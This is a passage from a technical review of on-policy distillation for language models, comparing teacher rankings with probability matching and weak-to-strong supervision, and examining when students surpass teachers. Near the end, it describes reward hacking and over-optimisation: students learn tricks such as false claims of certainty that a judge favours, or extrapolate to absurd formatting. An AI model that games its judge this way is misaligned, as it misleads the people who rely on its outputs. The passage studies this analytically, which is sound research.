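O3PD improved on matching by discarding the sizes of the teacher's preferences, while ADPA and TVKD did so by adding sizes. These findings need not conflict, because the sizes measure different things. O3PD discards gaps in raw probability, which partly reflect how common a wording is. ADPA uses the changes that preference training made, and TVKD uses an estimate of how promising a partial answer is.

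An experiment by Kwon and colleagues supports this explanation. When they added the teacher's raw log-probabilities to DPO's reward, the student scored 3.43 on MT-Bench, below the 3.70 it reached with DPO alone. When they added the teacher's values instead of its log-probabilities, the student scored 3.97.

In mathematics, *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) kept the teacher's signal only where its direction agreed with what the student had learned in earlier training. Even then, the signal was 3.7 times as strong at positions related to style as at mathematical ones. The method therefore takes only the direction of each update from the teacher and bases its strength on what the student learned earlier.

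*Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) goes further and gives every update the same strength. A token in the student's answer earns +1 if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and −1 if the teacher gives it a lower one. A teacher probability of 30% against the student's 29% counts as much as 90% against 1%. The paper concludes that this is enough for on-policy distillation, which is the closest independent support for O3PD's claim that sizes are unnecessary. However, this reward is not a ranking, because it changes sign once the student passes the teacher's probability, so that probability still determines where training stops.

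Neither direction nor order shows whether a token will help this particular student. A strong teacher may rank an elegant first step highly even though the student can't complete it. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) estimates how each of the teacher's choices would affect the student's expected reward and discourages those that would lower it. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) makes the related objection that matching treats all of the teacher's likely answers as worth copying, even if some are more useful than others. A likelihood ranking has the same flaw, so it may help only when the teacher's highest-ranked tokens are also good choices for the student.

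A stronger test would train with ranking and matching on the same tokens, tune the learning rate for each, and tune the divergence and temperature for matching. It would use several random seeds and include students trained on a shuffled order or without a teacher, as well as teachers with additional reinforcement learning. If ranking did better only with teachers that lacked this extra training, its main benefit might be avoiding the damage matching can do when a teacher adds little. If ranking also did better with the further-trained teachers, the case that order is a better signal than probability would be much stronger.

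## Can a student improve past its teacher this way?

A student can improve past its teacher if some of its answers are better than the teacher's and the teacher ranks them above the student's other answers. The student already produces these better answers some of the time, and training makes it produce them more often.

### Choosing between two answers

Suppose a student answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and writes two independent answers. Both are right with probability $p^2$, and exactly one is right with probability $2p(1-p)$. The teacher's choice affects accuracy only in a mixed pair, where it picks the right answer with probability $a$. The chosen answer is therefore right with probability

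$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)a$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $a = 0.7$, this is 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.7, or 0.384. The gain over $p$ is $p(1-p)(2a-1)$, which is 8.4 percentage points here.

The formula does not include the teacher's own chance of answering the question correctly. A teacher that could solve only 20% of such questions would still provide this gain if it judged 70% of the mixed pairs correctly. If each round made the student as accurate as the answers the teacher chose, and the teacher kept judging equally well, five rounds would take the student from 30% to 76%.

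The gain is largest when the student is right half of the time ($p = 0.5$). At $p = 0.01$ or $p = 0.99$ it is only 0.4 points, because almost no pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. The gain is zero if the teacher guesses, and negative if the teacher is wrong more often than right. A perfect teacher would raise accuracy from 30% to 51% by choosing between two answers, and to 94% by choosing among eight. But even a perfect teacher can't help if $p$ is zero, because the student never produces a correct answer to select.

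The formula applies to each question separately, so a student's average accuracy can be misleading. A student that always solves 30% of the questions and never solves the rest produces no mixed pairs. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *SWE-growth* with a model that repairs software bugs. The student made four attempts at each of 63 bugs, and tests decided whether each repair worked. All four attempts failed on 47 bugs and all four succeeded on three, so 79% of the groups had no mix of successes and failures for GRPO to compare.

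A different model, the teacher, solved 17 of the 47 bugs the student had failed at least once in four attempts. Liang and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's successful repairs, then retested it on five of the bugs it had always failed. The student now fixed three of them in some attempts but not others. Training on demonstrations can thus help the student produce a good answer some of the time, and training on comparisons can then make that answer more common.

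### When judging is easier than answering

The arithmetic depends on the judge choosing right answers more often than the student writes them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as positive when a verifier's pick from several answers is right more often than a single answer. In the example above, the gap is 8.4 points.

The verifier can be as simple as majority voting, which picks the model's most common answer across many attempts at the same question. With 32 attempts per question and no teacher, majority voting gave a positive gap on three of the paper's test sets.

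Small models, however, may not be able to judge their own work. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found that almost no verification method produced a positive gap for two 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models or for Llama-2 7B, although these models did solve some of the problems. The gap, measured relative to the room for improvement, tended to grow with the logarithm of pretraining compute. A small student may therefore write useful candidates without being able to tell which they are, which is a good reason to have a larger teacher do the ranking.

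The gap also depended on how the model was asked for a verdict. Medium and large models always had a positive gap when they reasoned before giving a verdict, but some models with 14 or 32 billion parameters had no positive gap when they gave a multiple-choice verdict. These models are old, but the result suggests that a teacher could rank better if it reasoned first.

A judge can also gain an advantage from extra information. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) used one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for every role. The model read a document, wrote a question about it, and answered the question many times without the document. Given the document again, it wrote a rubric and graded the answers.

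Huang and colleagues checked these grades against those of GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.34 (1 is perfect agreement). But for the best and worst answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini ranked the same one higher 85% of the time, or 82% if the judge had graded without the document. So $a$ depends on which pairs the judge compares, and a mediocre judge can be useful if training uses only the best and worst answers.

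DPO on these pairs raised the model's score on a set of health questions from 26.7% to 29.6%. A version of the model that had already learned to follow instructions improved less, from 40.4% to 41.1%. GPT-4o-mini is an imperfect standard, so the pairs' true accuracy could be higher or lower than 85%.

### Sharpening and new abilities

A model can also improve by shifting towards the answers it is most certain of. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls any process that does this "sharpening". It helps when those answers are also the best ones. The paper argues that they often are, but that finding them at the time of answering takes a lot of computation, so it is attractive to train the model to produce them directly.

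Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and three different wrong answers 20% of the time each. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them raises the right answer's probability to 57%. If the model always gave its most likely answer, it would always be right. But if the other 60% all went to one common misconception, always giving the most likely answer would make the model always wrong.

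Training on a ranking partly sharpens the student's predictions, because the loss keeps widening gaps between candidates that the student already has in the right order. The entropy term in TSD-KD sharpens them directly. But if the student prefers the misconception and the teacher prefers the right answer, training on the teacher's ranking can reverse the student's preference, which sharpening cannot do.

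Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. One test is pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. A student with a 1% chance of solving a problem per attempt will solve it 4% of the time with four attempts and 92% of the time with 256. If training improves the result for one attempt but not for 256, the student has become more reliable but can't solve any new problems. Song and Zheng therefore treat accuracy and coverage of correct solutions as separate outcomes.

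The distinction is less clear for long solutions. If a solution has 20 steps and the student gets each one right half of the time, it will get the whole solution right about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, its chance of getting the whole solution right rises to about 12%. The student could already do every step before training, but it would not have produced the full solution in any practical number of attempts. A token-level ranking works on the individual steps, so it could in principle produce such gains.

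Liang and colleagues provide some evidence that training can widen the range of problems a student solves. In a set of 688 real software problems, their student solved 20 after one round of training that neither the untrained student nor the teacher had solved. But results on individual problems changed a lot between tests. On a slightly larger set of 721, the trained student solved 65 problems that the untrained one had missed, and missed 44 that the untrained one had solved. Running the untrained student again would also have produced some new successes, so 20 probably overstates the gain. The training also used demonstrations and test results, not only comparisons.

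### The limit of a likelihood ranking

A teacher that judges answers may recognise a good answer it could not have written. Ranking by likelihood leaves much less room for this, because it orders candidates by how likely the teacher is to write them.

Suppose a student followed the teacher's token ranking at every position, and both models always wrote their most likely token. They would write the same answer until they reached a position where the ranked tokens didn't include the teacher's most likely one. There, the student would write a token that the teacher had rated lower. This could turn out better by luck, but nothing in the ranking makes that likely. Learning the ranking therefore cannot by itself explain why a student beats its teacher.

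An exception arises when both models sample tokens according to their probabilities. A teacher that gives its top-ranked token a probability of 60% writes it only 60% of the time. A student that has learned the same ranking with wider gaps between tokens might write it 95% of the time. If the teacher's top-ranked tokens were usually right, this sharpening would make the student better than the teacher, though the teacher could get the same benefit by sampling at a lower temperature.

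A student may have passed its teacher in the O3PD experiments. Han and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter student averaged 63.2% on the three mathematics competitions after learning from an 8-billion-parameter teacher, which scored 62.2% before any training of its own. They sampled answers at a temperature of 1, so sharpening could have contributed to the student's lead. But a one-point lead is also well within the range of chance.

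### The students that beat their teachers in TSD-KD

Kim and Baek report several larger leads, which they take as evidence for letting the student reason in its own words. The table lists every benchmark and pair of models where TSD-KD's student scored higher than its teacher in their main results. SciQ is a set of science questions, and MBPP tests programming.

| Benchmark and models | Teacher (%) | Untrained student (%) | Best other distillation method (%) | TSD-KD (%) |
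|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Qwen2.5 | 21.7 | 16.9 | 18.6 | 26.1 |
| MATH, Qwen3 | 22.4 | 21.0 | 22.8 | 28.0 |
| SciQ, Qwen2.5 | 86.4 | 85.5 | 87.9 | 93.0 |
| IFEval, Gemma2 | 64.7 | 62.6 | 65.8 | 66.5 |
| MBPP, Gemma2 | 40.0 | 39.2 | 40.6 | 40.4 |

In four of the five rows, at least one method without a ranking also took the student past the teacher. The untrained student was only 0.8 to 2.1 points behind the teacher in those rows, so a small improvement was enough. In the remaining row, MATH with the Qwen2.5 models, TSD-KD was the only method that took the student past the teacher.

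The teacher's score in that row is implausibly low as a measure of its mathematical ability. Huang and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5 model with half as many parameters on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from the same benchmark, and it scored 75.6%. A student would probably have to beat that score to truly surpass the 14-billion-parameter teacher, but TSD-KD's student scored 26.1%.

The Qwen3 result has the same problem. In Kim and Baek's test, Qwen3-8B scored only 22.4% on MATH, just 1.4 points above the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter student. On the school problems of GSM8K, it led by 16.6 points. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured 26.1% for the same model on AIME 2024, a much harder test than MATH, with its thinking phase switched off.

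These figures strengthen the suspicion that the MATH scores partly reflect answer format. Kim and Baek put four worked examples before each problem and used a standard automated test, which can mark a correct solution wrong if the final answer is not in the expected form. Regrading the teachers' and students' answers with a more flexible checker would show whether this affected the scores.

The other parts of TSD-KD also help explain how the student passed its teacher. Even without the ranking loss, they took the Qwen2.5 student slightly past its teacher on MATH. When Kim and Baek applied TSD-KD to text that did not come from the current student, the student still reached 24.9% on MATH, so most of its gain did not depend on learning from its own answers.

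TSD-KD also applies the ranking only to the opening of an answer, so the student never learns to follow the teacher throughout. This explains why the student's answers differ from the teacher's, but it gives no reason to expect a student with 1.5 billion parameters to finish a solution better than a teacher with 14 billion. If the two models make different mistakes, a student that opens like the teacher and continues in its own way could in theory do better than either, but the Gemma2 student still scored well below its teacher on MATH, at 18.9% against 25.8%.

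### Weaker models as teachers

Several studies have tested the idea more directly by using a supervisor that is weaker than the student from the start.

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters, on some human preferences between answers. They had this model label many more pairs, then used DPO to train students with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on its labels. A reward model rated these students about as highly as students trained on human labels, and sometimes higher. When the small model disagreed with the human label, its choice was the better answer nearly half the time.

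OPT-125M's labels even produced a better student than GPT-4's did when GPT-4 labelled the pairs from a prompt alone. OPT-125M had an advantage because it was trained on human preferences for the same kind of dialogue. The experiment supports the claim that a weak model can judge for a stronger one, but the pairs came from an existing dataset, so it did not test rankings of the student's own answers.

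Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, removed the judge. They assumed that a larger model's answer was better than a smaller one's, and trained a student at least as capable as both to prefer the larger model's answer. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter student learned to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average over 11 benchmarks matched that of Tülu 3, a model trained from the same starting point on preferences from GPT-4o and on answers from much larger models.

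Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer weak answers from older models to even worse ones, and its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9% to 64.5%. Training it to imitate those same weak answers instead lowered the average to 56.1%.

In one of their experiments, training the student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to prefer its own answers to those of its 3-billion-parameter sibling raised its average from 63.9% to 64.3%. Training it to prefer the sibling's answers lowered the average to 63.2%. These differences are small but in the expected directions, and the training data contained no answer better than the student could already write.

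Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a proof for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Suppose good answers depend on substance and not on flattery, so the ideal weights for the two are 1 and 0. One weak model has weights of 0.3 and 1, and a weaker one has 0.1 and 1. Both are bad examples to copy because they rely mostly on flattery. But subtracting the weaker model's weights from the other's leaves 0.2 and 0, which points in the same direction as the ideal weights. In practice the errors won't cancel completely, but Geng and colleagues prove that the difference can still improve a strong student with high probability.

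The pair-selection formula gives the accuracy of the chosen answers. A student that learns from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers may become more accurate than the chosen ones, so the formula does not set an upper limit on the student's accuracy.

A weak model can also help by commenting on an answer instead of ranking it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. On 60 competition problems, Qwen3-8B improved from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems, with criticism from Qwen3-1.7B, which could solve only 40.0% of the problems itself.

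Larger tests showed that the quality of the criticism mattered more on some tasks than on others. Jin and colleagues let Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, make 16 attempts at each question and counted a success if any attempt was right. On difficult science questions, it succeeded 83.8% of the time without criticism, 90.4% with it, and 83.3% with deliberately chosen bad criticism. On instruction following, even bad criticism raised the result from 77.8% to 88.0%. Much of that gain may therefore come from the chance to revise.

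Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to give the answers it would have given after criticism, but without receiving any. They report that the model improved over successive rounds. Unlike a ranking, criticism can lead to an answer that was not among the original candidates. But their method keeps a criticism only if the revised answer is correct, so it needs a reliable source of correct answers as well as the weak critic.

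### Matching can also pass the teacher

Yu and colleagues obtained clearer student-over-teacher results with probability matching. They built an artificial teacher from three models. Let $z_{\text{base}}$ be the logits of the untrained student, $z^+$ those of a smaller, trained model and $z^-$ those of the same small model before its training. The teacher's distribution is

$$P = \text{softmax}\left(z_{\text{base}} + \alpha(z^+ - z^-)\right)$$

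where $\alpha$ sets how strongly to apply the change. If the small model's training raised the logit of "subtract" by 1 and left the others alone, then with $\alpha = 1$ the artificial teacher would be the untrained student with its logit for "subtract" raised by 1. As in the delta learning experiments, subtraction removes the weaknesses that the two small models share.

The student was Qwen3-8B, and the small model was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The student's average on four competitions rose from 17.0% to 51.8%, above the trained small model's 48.8%. Training the student to match the small model in the ordinary way raised its average only to 46.5%. On programming, the student finished at 60.9%, just below the 61.5% of the small model trained for that subject.

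In another test, both small models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, were untrained and weaker than the student. The student still improved from 17.0% to 23.0% in mathematics and from 57.6% to 58.8% in programming. Each mathematics result averages 32 attempts per problem, so the gains are much larger than the sampling noise.

Song and Zheng describe another matching method, γOPD. Students trained with it exceeded their teachers' reported scores when they were the same size as their teacher or had several teachers, but a student smaller than its teacher scored lower than the teacher. This fits the results of Yu and colleagues, whose student was twice as large as the small expert. In such cases the student has unused capacity, while in ordinary distillation a small student has to surpass a much larger model.

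### What happens over repeated rounds

The student's rise from 30% to 76% over five rounds depends on the assumption that the teacher has a 70% chance of being right about every mixed pair. A teacher could have the same overall accuracy by always being right about 70% of the questions and always wrong about the rest. The first round would then give the same average, 38.4%, but further rounds would move the student towards perfect accuracy on the first group and zero on the second. These systematic errors would make its average level off at 70%, whereas random errors would only slow its improvement.

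A rare flaw can spread in the same way. Suppose 1% of the student's answers contain a trick, such as false claims of certainty, that the teacher always ranks first. If the student learns to match the chosen answers, the share doubles to about 2% after one round and reaches 72% after seven. Huang and colleagues call it reward hacking when the answer chosen for training is worse than the rejected one. About 15% of their pairs met this definition when judged by GPT-4o-mini.

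Training a student until it exploits the judge's mistakes is called over-optimisation. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) notes that even a decent reward model only approximates what people want, and that optimising too hard for it can make the trained model worse.

Geng and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which normally put 5.9 bold headings in an answer, to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two. The trained model wrote 81.1 headings on average, turning nearly every word into one. It had learned that more headings were better, and it extrapolated far past three because the pairs set no upper limit. The same extrapolation allowed other students to write better answers than the weak ones they learned from.

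Repeated rounds also reduce the variety of the student's answers, which the ranking depends on. A student that is right 30% of the time produces mixed pairs, with one right and one wrong answer, 42% of the time. If the teacher picks the wrong answer in 70% of them, five rounds reduce the student's accuracy on that question to 4%, and only about 8% of its pairs are then mixed. Even a much better teacher would then have few chances to correct the mistake. Too much sharpening causes a similar problem. When Kim and Baek applied their entropy term to every token instead of the most uncertain 10%, the student did worse than with no entropy term at all.

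The teacher's corrections can also become less useful as the student improves. *WDL-OPD* (2026) points out that every update changes the text the student writes, and therefore the contexts in which the teacher must give its next corrections. It cites evidence that on-policy distillation works only while the teacher has some useful ability that the student lacks.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026, *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*) measured this decline in a student model that transcribes images of text. The student had to copy misspelled words exactly, and the teacher could see the correct transcription. They counted a signal as beneficial when the teacher gave a correct token a higher probability than the student did, or a wrong token a lower one. Early in training, when the student copied 7% of the misspelled words correctly, there were 12.6 beneficial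 signals for every harmful one. By the time it copied 98% correctly, there was about one beneficial signal for every nine harmful ones, although the teacher had not changed.

Part of this decline may be specific to matching probabilities, which makes the student less confident in a correct answer whenever the teacher is less confident than the student. Ranking should do less harm in these cases. But it doesn't protect the student when the teacher ranks outputs in the wrong order, and these errors matter more as the student makes fewer mistakes of its own.

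Wang and colleagues responded by reducing the teacher's influence as the student's scores rose, and switching it off for any page on which one of the student's attempts was nearly perfect. Their 2-billion-parameter student copied 59.9% of the altered words in a separate test, compared with 55.5% when the teacher's influence stayed constant and 51.5% with reinforcement learning alone. For another student of the same size, constant influence reduced the result from 52.6% to 41.7%.

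Even with a reliable judge, the gains tend to level off. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, tests decided which repairs worked, and the training tasks changed with the student. The student's score on real software problems rose from 27.7% to 31.7% by the third stage of training, then stopped improving at about 32.0%. Ten times as many starting tasks raised the final score to 33.3%, still below the main teacher's 38.5%. With a teacher slightly weaker than the untrained student (192 of 688 problems solved, compared with 195), one round of training raised the student's total to 208.
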